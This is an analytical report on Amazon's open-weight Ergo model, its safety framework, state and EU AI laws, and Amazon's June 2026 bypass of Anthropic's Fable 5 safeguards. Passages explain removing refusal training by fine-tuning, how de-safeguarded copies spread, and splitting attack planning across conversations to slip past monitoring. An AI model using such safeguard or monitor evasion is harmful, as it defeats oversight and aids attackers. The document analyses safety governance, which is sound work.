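Amazon kept Nova 2 Pro in preview for a year, but it let anyone download its next general-purpose model on the day of release. On 1 December 2026 it put the weights of Ergo on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and began selling access to it through Bedrock. Amazon built Ergo, which handles only text, for writing software and for agentic work, meaning long jobs that a model carries out on its own. Bedrock already carried more than 100 open-weight models from other developers, but Ergo is the first that Amazon built from scratch, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026).

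Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training. Its "mixture of experts" design divides the model into many smaller networks and switches on only those needed, about 55 billion parameters at a time. This makes Ergo fast and cheap to run for its size.

Frontier Model Research, the group that received the resources Amazon took from Nova, built Ergo. Faisal (2026) writes in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that Amazon assembled the team 11 months earlier under Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president, and that Ergo is the team's first model. DeSantis presented Ergo at AWS's annual conference. He is therefore probably one of the executives whom testers must tell under the Framework if Ergo reaches a threshold.

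Amazon's promise about later Nova models does not cover Ergo, but the Framework does. It applies to every frontier model Amazon develops, and Amazon describes Ergo in its announcement as a "frontier open-weights model".

### How Ergo compares with other models

Amazon's announcement reports Ergo's results on twelve tests, covering coding, science, machine learning and office work, along with scores for twelve other models. Ergo's ranking varies considerably by subject.

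| Test (higher is better) | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (previous generation) | Claude Opus 5.5 (current generation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 20.8 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 9.0 | 61.2 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 29.6 | 16.9 | 57.5 |

DeSantis told the conference that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close to them. That is fair for some of the coding tests but greatly overstates Ergo's performance in science, where Opus 5.5 solved almost three times as many tasks. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Ergo 38 points on its general index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47.

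None of the twelve other models is a Nova model, so Amazon's results allow only an indirect comparison with its earlier work. In Amazon's tests a year earlier, the Nova 2 Pro preview matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks. Ergo beat Opus 4.8, a later and stronger Claude model, on 11 of the 12 tests in the announcement. Ergo is therefore almost certainly the most capable model Amazon has released, at least for software.

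So Amazon can't rely on its Nova reports to clear Ergo. The hacking results are the clearest example. Nova 2 Lite's main weakness was failing to finish attacks, but Amazon advertises Ergo as a model that "explores the problem, verifies its work, and stops once the task is complete", which is the kind of persistence Lite lacked.

### Why customers want the weights

Amazon writes that customers asked for control, so they could run a model on their own hardware or train it further on their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that they particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) quotes DeSantis, who gave the reasons as security, regulation and continuity of supply. The strongest open models are Chinese, and a bank or a defence supplier may not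 be willing or allowed to use them.

Amazon's customers have reason to worry about losing access to a model. A company that built a product on Nova Premier in May 2025 had to replace the model by September 2026 because Amazon switched it off. A company that runs Ergo on its own servers avoids this risk, because no one else can switch off its copy.

Privacy is another reason to run the weights locally. KIberblick points out that customers in Amazon's European regions can use Ergo on Bedrock only through worldwide routing, so a hospital in Frankfurt can't be sure that Amazon will process its requests inside the EU.

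Cost is also a factor. Millward cites a Capgemini survey in which 59% of senior executives said their AI spending had gone well over budget. Open-weight models handled 7.3% of the traffic on a gateway run by the data company Databricks in July 2026 and 30.9% in November. If Amazon had not released its model's weights, much of this demand would have gone to models whose developers have made no promises like those in the Framework.

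### What Amazon tells people who download Ergo

Ergo comes with its own licence, which KIberblick describes as generous but not open source. Anyone may use the model commercially, modify it, pass it on and sell it, as long as they include the licence with every copy. A company that offers Ergo to others as a hosted service needs a separate contract with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in twelve months.

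According to KIberblick, the licence's acceptable use policy forbids fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberate attempts to bypass the model's safety protections. Amazon also requires human oversight when people use Ergo for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, and it states that it has not designed or evaluated Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The risks of those uses, such as unfairly rejecting applicants, are different from the ones in the Framework, which deals with weapons, serious cyberattacks and runaway AI research.

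AWS also told Millward's publication, CRN, that customers who download, fine-tune or host Ergo are responsible for evaluating and safeguarding what they build. This makes sense for ordinary risks, since a bank knows better than Amazon whether its chatbot might leak account details, but it doesn't work for the three thresholds. The bank has no biologists to test whether the model helps with pathogens, and a person who wants that help won't run a safety evaluation first. Only Amazon could have tested for this before release, and it promised in the Framework to do so.

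A web search on 5 December 2026, four days after the release, found no threshold report on Ergo, no published verdict on the three thresholds and no outside evaluator who reported testing it. Neither Millward nor KIberblick mentions any of these. There could still be a short safety statement in the model card on Hugging Face or in the Bedrock documentation, which would satisfy the letter of Amazon's promise to publish information "in connection with" a launch. Amazon may also have run full tests and not yet written them up. For both Premier and Nova 2 Lite, though, it published at least a verdict and a list of tests on launch day.

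### Which safeguards survive a download

The safeguards that Amazon lists in the Framework fare very differently once someone downloads the weights.

| Safeguard | Ergo on Bedrock | A downloaded copy of Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous material from training data | Works | Works, and is hard to undo |
| Training the model to refuse | Works | Works until someone trains the refusals out |
| Runtime filters | Amazon can run them | Absent unless the new host adds its own |
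| Monitoring for abuse | Amazon can run it | Amazon sees nothing |
| Updating or withdrawing the model | Amazon can do it at any time | Amazon can't recall the copy |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No longer relevant | No longer relevant |

Data filtering is the most robust of these. If Amazon excluded papers on growing a dangerous virus from the training data, a user who wanted to restore that knowledge would have to find the papers and either train the model on them or paste them into a prompt. Ergo accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several books, so pasting is easy for anyone who already has the papers. But someone who has them needs less help, and the filtered model can no longer supply information that the user didn't know to look for.

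Refusal training is much weaker. A developer with some skill can train a model a little further until it stops refusing, and this doesn't take the data or computing power that built the model in the first place. KIberblick reported on 2 December, one day after the release, that altered versions of Ergo with the protections bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Anyone who uses them breaks Amazon's licence. That will matter to a company with a legal department, and not at all to somebody planning a chemical attack. (Removing refusals doesn't teach the model anything. If Ergo knows little about nerve agents, the altered versions will cheerfully give bad advice.)

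People can use Ergo without Amazon's filters even if they don't download it. By 3 December, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price list on ModelIndex.ai, showed nine providers serving the model, one at a lower price than Amazon's. Each provider decides whether to screen requests. Amazon could usefully write safety conditions into the contracts that larger hosts need, but smaller hosts don't need a contract.

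The most serious practical barrier is the hardware. KIberblick lists the smallest official version at 626 gigabytes, which needs at least eight Nvidia B200 chips or four of the newer GB300s. But the chips can be rented. If a B200 costs $4 an hour, eight cost about $770 a day, which would deter someone with little money or motivation but not a well-funded group attempting a weapon.

When Nemesys found that Nova 2 Lite helped people plan radiological attacks, Amazon strengthened its filters and added monitoring. It could do the same for Ergo on Bedrock, but not for copies elsewhere.

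### Why the maximal capability evaluation decides the matter

The Framework lets Amazon release a hosted model despite a bad result in the maximal capability evaluation if added protections make up for it. The hypothetical model from the Premier discussion raised novices' scores by 30 points without filters and by 5 with them. Amazon could defend selling that model on Bedrock because customers would get the version that adds 5 points.

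If Amazon published the weights of the same model, anyone could have the version that adds 30. The Framework calls for protections that prevent "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors", and refusals that strangers can remove within a day don't meet that standard. Data filtering might, but Amazon has to do it before or during training, so a bad test result would mean retraining a very expensive model. In practice, Amazon shouldn't release the weights of a model that reaches a threshold. It could still sell the model on Bedrock with filters.

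Almost everything therefore depends on whether the first test finds what the model can do. Testers of an open-weight model have to try whatever a capable downloader might try, including removing the filters, training out refusals, training the model further on the dangerous task and giving it good software tools. Nobody needs to steal Ergo's weights, and the licence lets every downloader retrain the model. Amazon could defend testing Premier with its filters on because customers faced them too, but it can't make that argument for Ergo.

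A mistake also lasts longer after the weights are released. If a researcher discovers in March 2027 that Ergo gives dangerous help, Amazon can take it off Bedrock and Hugging Face, but the downloaded copies will go on working. They may get more useful as programmers write better agent software to run them, so a cautious tester would want a model to be well short of the threshold on release day.

The usual delay in publishing is also more harmful here. If a report on Ergo took as long as the two Nova reports did, it would appear between 26 January and 7 February 2027. People would already have been running the model for two months before they saw any warning in it, and they would have no obligation to update anything.

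One safety benefit of open weights is that outsiders don't need Amazon's permission to run these tests. METR had to ask Amazon to repeat some of its work on Premier with the safeguards off. Anyone with the hardware can now test Ergo that way. But they can do so only after the release, when Amazon has already made the decision the tests should have informed.

### Does Ergo add anything to Kimi K3.1 Pro?

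Amazon's best defence of the release is that a better open model already existed. The CBRN and cyber thresholds count only the help a model gives beyond other public tools, and anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, before Ergo came out. In Amazon's own table, Kimi beats Ergo on eight of the twelve tests, and three of Ergo's four wins are on Amazon's private benchmark. Kimi did much better on the science tasks, so an attacker who wants help with chemistry or biology has little reason to prefer Ergo. Ergo is also almost certainly below the threshold for automated research, because a model that solves about a fifth of Amazon's longest software tasks is far from able to replace a research team.

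The defence is weaker for hacking, because none of the twelve is a dedicated hacking test. Hacking is largely programming, so a model that becomes much better at programming will also learn much of hacking without being trained on attacks. Ergo is a strong programmer, so it is probably far better at hacking than Nova 2 Lite, and it could be better than Kimi despite trailing Kimi on most public tests.

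Amazon may well have removed attack material from Ergo's training data, since it lists that safeguard in the Framework. If Amazon published Ergo's score on the forty challenges it gave Nova 2 Lite, outsiders could judge how much hacking ability remains. Even a high score wouldn't prove that Ergo had crossed the cyber threshold, because practice challenges don't test whether a model can find valuable new flaws in real software.

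Ergo is also now one of the public tools against which Amazon will measure the uplift from its future models. Its next model could therefore be as dangerous as Ergo, however dangerous that turns out to be, and count as providing no uplift.

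## The promised yearly review and the new legal duties

Ergo fits badly with the Framework Amazon wrote in February 2025. The Framework lists, among safeguards already in use, training that makes models "resilient to malicious customer fine-tuning efforts", yet KIberblick found altered versions of Ergo in circulation one day after its release. Much of the rest concerns protecting a model's weights from theft, which serves no purpose when Amazon has released the weights itself.

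Amazon calls the Framework a "living document" and promises to revisit it "at least annually" and to update it when the technology changes significantly. The first review was due in February 2026, and the second is due in February 2027.

### A review that changed nothing, or no review

Four web searches found no revised Framework and no statement that Amazon had reviewed it. They may have missed an update, because search indexes can lag by months and the searches did not cover every page of Amazon's own sites.

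The other evidence does not show whether Amazon missed the review date, because all of it comes from the Framework's first year, before the review was overdue. The Nova 2 Lite report of January 2026 and Amazon's report to the OECD from the previous autumn both cite the original text. An index that METR kept in about December 2025 has a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but only a publication date for Amazon. These sources show only that Amazon had not revised the text early.

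Even proof that the framework's text had not changed would not show whether Amazon had done the yearly review, because Amazon promised to update the text only "as necessary". Amazon could show outsiders that it had done a review without making changes by adding a dated line to the first page.

A review with no changes would have been defensible in February 2026, though not obviously right. Nemesys had just found that Nova 2 Lite helped people plan radiological attacks, and a careful reviewer would have wanted to state whether strong help with one type of weapon is enough to cross the threshold. Leaving the framework unchanged is much harder to defend after Ergo. Amazon could have rewritten the passages on fine-tuning and stolen weights before 1 December, and because it promised to update the text for significant developments, it can't wait for the next anniversary.

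In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that five of Amazon's competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. They did so as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, and comply with it. A developer must also publish a transparency report on its website before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

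The duty to comply is the biggest change. A company that ignored its own framework in 2025 had broken a promise, whereas a covered company that does so now breaks the law. The law firm ZwillGen adds that misleading statements or disclosures may bring civil liability. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*. (The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations, probably from an earlier draft of the bill.)

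*California's SB 53*, a compliance guide by the lawyer Glassman, advises large developers to update their frameworks annually, disclose material changes, and keep redacted material for five years. For a result like the radiological one, a covered company could then leave the size of the gain out of its public report but would still have the figure on file if the state asked.

California has left most of the content of the frameworks to the companies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify what they claim. This is sensible when the companies know most about the technology, but it gives them a reason to promise less, because the state can sue a company for breaking the promises in its framework.

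Anthropic dealt with this by publishing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations in December 2025 and keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. Amazon could do the same. If it instead adopted the Framework of February 2025 as its legal document, the yearly review and the promise to publish at launch would become enforceable. The text would also need additions. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that a framework must explain how the company incorporates national, international and industry standards. Amazon's mentions the US standards agency NIST and the Frontier Model Forum mainly as organizations with which it shares findings.

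Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the hacking incident at OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, thought the narrower law was a mistake.

### Whether SB 53 covers Amazon

A large frontier developer must have annual revenue above $500 million, which Amazon takes in within a day. It must also have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

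Only the compute test is uncertain. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, counted just three models above the threshold, from developers including OpenAI and xAI. This makes it unlikely, though still possible, that Nova Premier is one of them.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token in the training data. Ergo uses about 55 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about 330 billion operations, and reaching California's line of 10^26 would take about 300 trillion tokens. Developers of large open models who disclosed a figure in 2024 and 2025 mostly reported 15 to 40 trillion. Ergo also had some later training on practice tasks, which can take a lot of compute for a coding model. Even so, it is more likely to be below California's line than above it.

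Amazon could be covered anyway. Starting to train a large enough model is sufficient, so an unfinished successor to Ergo would bring the company under the law before any customer saw it. Its stake in Anthropic does not have this effect, because the duties fall on whoever trained the model. (Investment can matter in the other direction. Steptoe notes that a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, possibly including major investors, so Amazon's money could push a small AI company over the revenue line.)

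The web searches for a revised Framework also found no Amazon framework written for SB 53. That does not show a violation, because Amazon may have no model above the compute threshold, may regard the existing Framework as sufficient, or may have published a document that the searches missed.

The nearest thing found is Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, which looks like a response to another California law. That law requires developers to post documentation about their training data by the start of 2026, according to the opening digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Amazon's disclosure gives little information even about data, putting the size at anywhere from "thousands to trillions of data points". On safety, Amazon cites one model, Nova Premier, and says that both internal experts and independent outsiders tested it in areas that include weapons, hacking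 and automated research. This is literally true, but a reader would probably assume that outsiders had looked at all three areas, when none reviewed the hacking tests.

### The EU Code and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and Amazon and other companies signed it. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. METR drew on both the Code and SB 53 when it compared company policies in December 2025.

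The Code's safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. By the same rule of thumb, Ergo would reach the European threshold with about 30 trillion tokens, well within the ordinary range. So the same model could easily fall outside SB 53 and still be covered by the European rules.

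A company with such a model must write a safety framework, assess it at least every twelve months, and normally send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. It does not have to publish all of this, so Amazon may have reviewed its safety policy and documented Ergo for EU regulators without anyone else seeing the result. This is another reason not to assume that Amazon skipped a test because it published no document about it. The penalties are also much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Amazon would be about $20 billion.

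New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted all concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a company that prepared properly for California's law should find much of New York's familiar.

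*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed, which explains why these laws resemble Amazon's Framework. The study also notes that the federal government wants a national law that would override state laws, so California's duties may not last.

### What Amazon told the OECD

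Amazon's report to the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the Hiroshima reporting scheme, is dated 31 October 2025 in one copy and 4 November in another. Both dates fall between the two threshold reports. In it, Amazon says that it uses maximal capability assessments to evaluate its Nova models against the Framework's thresholds, and that it adds safeguards before deploying any model that reaches a threshold.

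The threshold reports support only part of this. Amazon wrote about the Nova family but cited evidence only for Premier, the only model with a threshold report at the time. Customers were then also using Micro, Lite, Pro and Sonic. Some of Premier's tests also ran with its filters on, so calling them "maximal" is an overstatement.

Amazon described its outside reviews more carefully to the OECD than in the Premier report, where its staff wrote that external reviewers "concur" that the model was safe to release. It told the OECD that Nemesys assessed CBRN risks and METR assessed automated research, and it named no outside reviewer for hacking, all of which is accurate. But it called their work "independent verification", although the Nemesys finding was closer to a warning.

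Amazon also now says it uses benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies "as appropriate", a qualification that is not in the corresponding passage of the Framework. This looser wording better matches what it did for Premier, which had no published uplift study with a control group.

In an answer about privacy, Amazon says that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts. Elsewhere it says that automated systems monitor for misuse after a model's release. Both can be true if software checks each exchange as it passes, but someone who spread the planning of a radiological attack over thirty innocent-looking conversations would be hard to catch that way. This limit matters because monitoring was part of Amazon's remedy for Nova 2 Lite. Amazon may keep some record of suspicious patterns without keeping the prompts, though it gives no detail in its answer.

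Otherwise the report adds little to what Amazon had already published. Ten of its sixteen answers on risk and security refer the reader back to the Framework, and another passage repeats the Framework's paragraphs on research partnerships almost word for word. (At least one person at Amazon therefore had the Framework open in October 2025, but copying from a policy is not reviewing it.)

### If Amazon released a model with no published test

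Suppose that in March 2027 Amazon puts a new general-purpose model on Bedrock and publishes nothing about weapons, hacking or automated research.

Under the Framework alone, Amazon would have broken its promise to publish information in connection with the launch. It could repair much of the damage by posting a report two months later and arguing that this was still connected to the launch. The Framework's rules fall under a company-wide governance programme meant to show whether staff follow them, but Amazon keeps the findings internal. Neither the Framework nor the Seoul commitments include penalties, so Amazon would face some bad press and perhaps lose a few customers.

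Whether Amazon would be violating SB 53 depends on the size of the training run. If Amazon used 2 × 10^26 operations, it would be in violation from the moment the model went on sale, even if it had tested the model thoroughly. The Attorney General would need to prove only that the website had no report, not that the model was dangerous. If Amazon's published framework promised tests or disclosure at launch, breaking that promise could count as a further violation. The maximum penalty for two violations would be $2 million, which Amazon earns in a few minutes.

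The fine is therefore not much of a deterrent, but a lawsuit might be. State lawyers could demand records of which tests Amazon ran and when, which no outsider can do under the Framework. The law also strengthens protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a test never took place. California has shown that it will go to court over testing. In November 2026 its Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

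SB 53 has no thresholds of its own, so a company that promised little, ran two benchmarks and accurately described them in a thin report would probably comply. Amazon's Framework is stricter in that it names the dangers and bars Amazon from deploying a model that reaches a threshold until the company has added appropriate safeguards.

If the same model took 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would require nothing, and in California the matter would depend on Amazon keeping its word. Amazon gave its word in September 2026, when it said that AI labs should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

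Ten weeks later Amazon released Ergo. If Ergo's training passed 10^26 operations, Amazon should have published a transparency report on its own website by 1 December, and it is unclear whether a model card on Hugging Face would count. The rough figures above suggest that training more likely fell short of that threshold. In that case, California requires nothing of Amazon for Ergo, even though it is the one model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

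## Amazon's warning about Anthropic's models in June 2026

Neither the Framework nor California's law makes Amazon responsible for Claude, which it sells on Anthropic's behalf. Yet Amazon's most consequential safety test of 2026 was of Claude. In June, its researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told US officials about it. About a day later, Anthropic had switched the model off for all customers worldwide.

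People disagree about why Jassy spoke up, because Amazon owns part of Anthropic, supplies and sells its models, and competes with it.

### What ties Amazon to Anthropic

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023. By 30 June 2026 it had invested $18 billion, according to its quarterly report, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The first $8 billion went into convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. The other $10 billion bought non-voting preferred stock in two purchases between April and June 2026. Amazon can invest up to $15 billion more under a financing agreement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's money depends on milestones, but Anthropic blacked out the units of computing capacity behind them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what would release the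 next payment.

When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued those shares at about $161 billion at the offer price. Converting all of Amazon's notes would raise its holding to 23.6%, but Amazon can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%. It chose not to waive that cap for the listing, so it apparently cannot convert the remaining notes for now.

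None of this gives Amazon a say in how Anthropic runs its business. Amazon's shares carry no vote, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect most of the board and is run by people with no financial interest in the company. Amazon couldn't use its shares to delay the release of a Claude model it thought unsafe.

The computing contract is worth about two-thirds as much as the stake. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". In return it gets up to 5 gigawatts of capacity to train and run Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

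Amazon also sells Claude. In April 2026 it said that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude models on AWS. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023.

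Amazon competes with Claude through the Nova models and, since December, Ergo, but it also offers Claude to its own customers. On 2 December, the day after it released Ergo, Amazon announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres, on equipment that AWS installs and operates. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) presents this as a service for regulated industries and governments that must keep data on their own premises. Customers gave the same need as one reason for wanting Ergo's weights.

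Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It also warns that these companies can see its prices and may learn things that help their own products. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into these deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Lichtenberg quotes her as saying that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

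### Four days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, while Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to everyone. Amazon sold Fable 5 through Bedrock from launch and told customers that it came with "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use".

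Amazon's researchers were testing those safeguards the same week, and they found a way to make the model give information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a previously scheduled call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's most capable models. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's.

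Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the approach sound more deliberate. According to Axios, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Both versions could be true if Axios was describing the second conversation. But the claim that the first call was about something else comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to make the warning look unplanned.

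The accounts differ more seriously about Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic say the government first raised a national security threat at about 1 p.m., gave no details, and set a 90-minute deadline.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by shutting down both models for everyone worldwide. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

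Officials had other concerns besides Amazon's report. Nolan (2026) lists worries about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Jassy's call probably set the timing of the export ban, but officials would hardly have imposed it within a day if they had not already been worried about Anthropic.

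### Who reported it, and how the companies answered

The Information, a technology news site, first reported Jassy's concerns on Saturday 13 June. Reuters then cited its own source, one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) carries the Reuters story in full. The same weekend, The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy had spoken to the Treasury Secretary.

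Amazon neither confirmed nor denied any of it. A spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon does not share the details. That statement describes a government asking for advice, but in Herrera and Nolan's account Jassy raised the subject.

On 30 June, Anthropic confirmed part of the story in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The existence of the research is therefore well established, but accounts of the phone calls still rest on unnamed sources.

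Anthropic had already disputed how much the research mattered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the finding narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. The company argued that recalling a model on these grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the rule to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through an open legal process grounded in technical facts.

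By 30 June it had run the comparison. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could match what Fable 5 had produced in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. (Anthropic had given her the report, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Amazon has not published the report or answered these claims.)

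A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed the order more on Anthropic's attitude than on the flaw. According to this person, Anthropic dismissed the problem as isolated, and there would have been no order if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access.

### How access returned

Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, and the first talks ended in deadlock. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks, but Anthropic promised only to restore it to AWS and the other clouds "as quickly as possible".

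In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But the filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to its strongest models, and began drafting a shared scale for judging how serious such a bypass is, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners. The draft asks four things about a bypass:

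- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

The first of these is close to the "material uplift" test in Amazon's own Framework but clearer, because Anthropic states that weaker AI models count as existing tools, a question Amazon left open in 2025. If Amazon signs up to the new scale, it will accept a definition for other companies' models that it did not include in the Framework for its own.

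### Why did Jassy speak up?

The simplest explanation is that Amazon, as a cloud provider, found a security problem and reported it. Amazon was selling Fable 5 to banks and government agencies, so it had an interest in whether the safeguards worked. It told Anthropic, and Jassy asked officials to be concerned about the whole industry. At least five other companies contacted the government around the same time. Amazon then helped Anthropic review the evidence. Amazon's concern could be sincere even if Anthropic was right about the finding. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Amazon might reasonably have thought that any gap in Fable 5's safeguards deserved attention at the highest level.

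The cyber threshold in Amazon's own Framework counts only the help a model gives beyond what is already public. If weaker models really could do the same as Fable 5, the report's results would have counted for little had Fable 5 been an Amazon model. Amazon could answer that the safeguards were the issue, since the Framework also covers whether malicious users can reliably get past them. One narrow bypass found by professional researchers doesn't settle whether they can.

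The suspicious explanation is that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor, more plausibly by slowing Anthropic down than by taking its customers. Amazon stood to win few sales directly, because Nova was no substitute for Fable 5 in June 2026 and customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8. But an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would now need to go through the government first, a rule that burdens the strongest developers and leaves companies like Amazon alone. The rule soon reached beyond Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Amazon had by then been building the team behind Ergo for about six months, and a slower Anthropic would have helped that team catch up.

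But Amazon had a strong financial reason not to hurt Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported on 4 June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, at a price that valued the company at $380 billion. Investors had since valued it at $965 billion. If Amazon's stake rose in proportion, it was worth nearly $190 billion in the week of the call, and each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $1.9 billion. Amazon would also lose its fees on Fable 5 for as long as the model was off. It seems very unlikely that the Nova business could have gained enough to make up for these losses.

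Some people have instead asked why an investor would damage its own investment. Axios raised the question the day after the shutdown, and Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". The most likely explanation is that Jassy didn't expect the shutdown. The government had never before forced a developer to limit a leading model, so he had little reason on Thursday afternoon to predict a global shutdown. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, which makes the call look careless, though not disloyal. Staying silent was also risky. If criminals had used Fable 5 in a serious attack and it later emerged that Amazon had known of a weakness, Amazon would have suffered as both a shareholder in Anthropic and a seller of its models.

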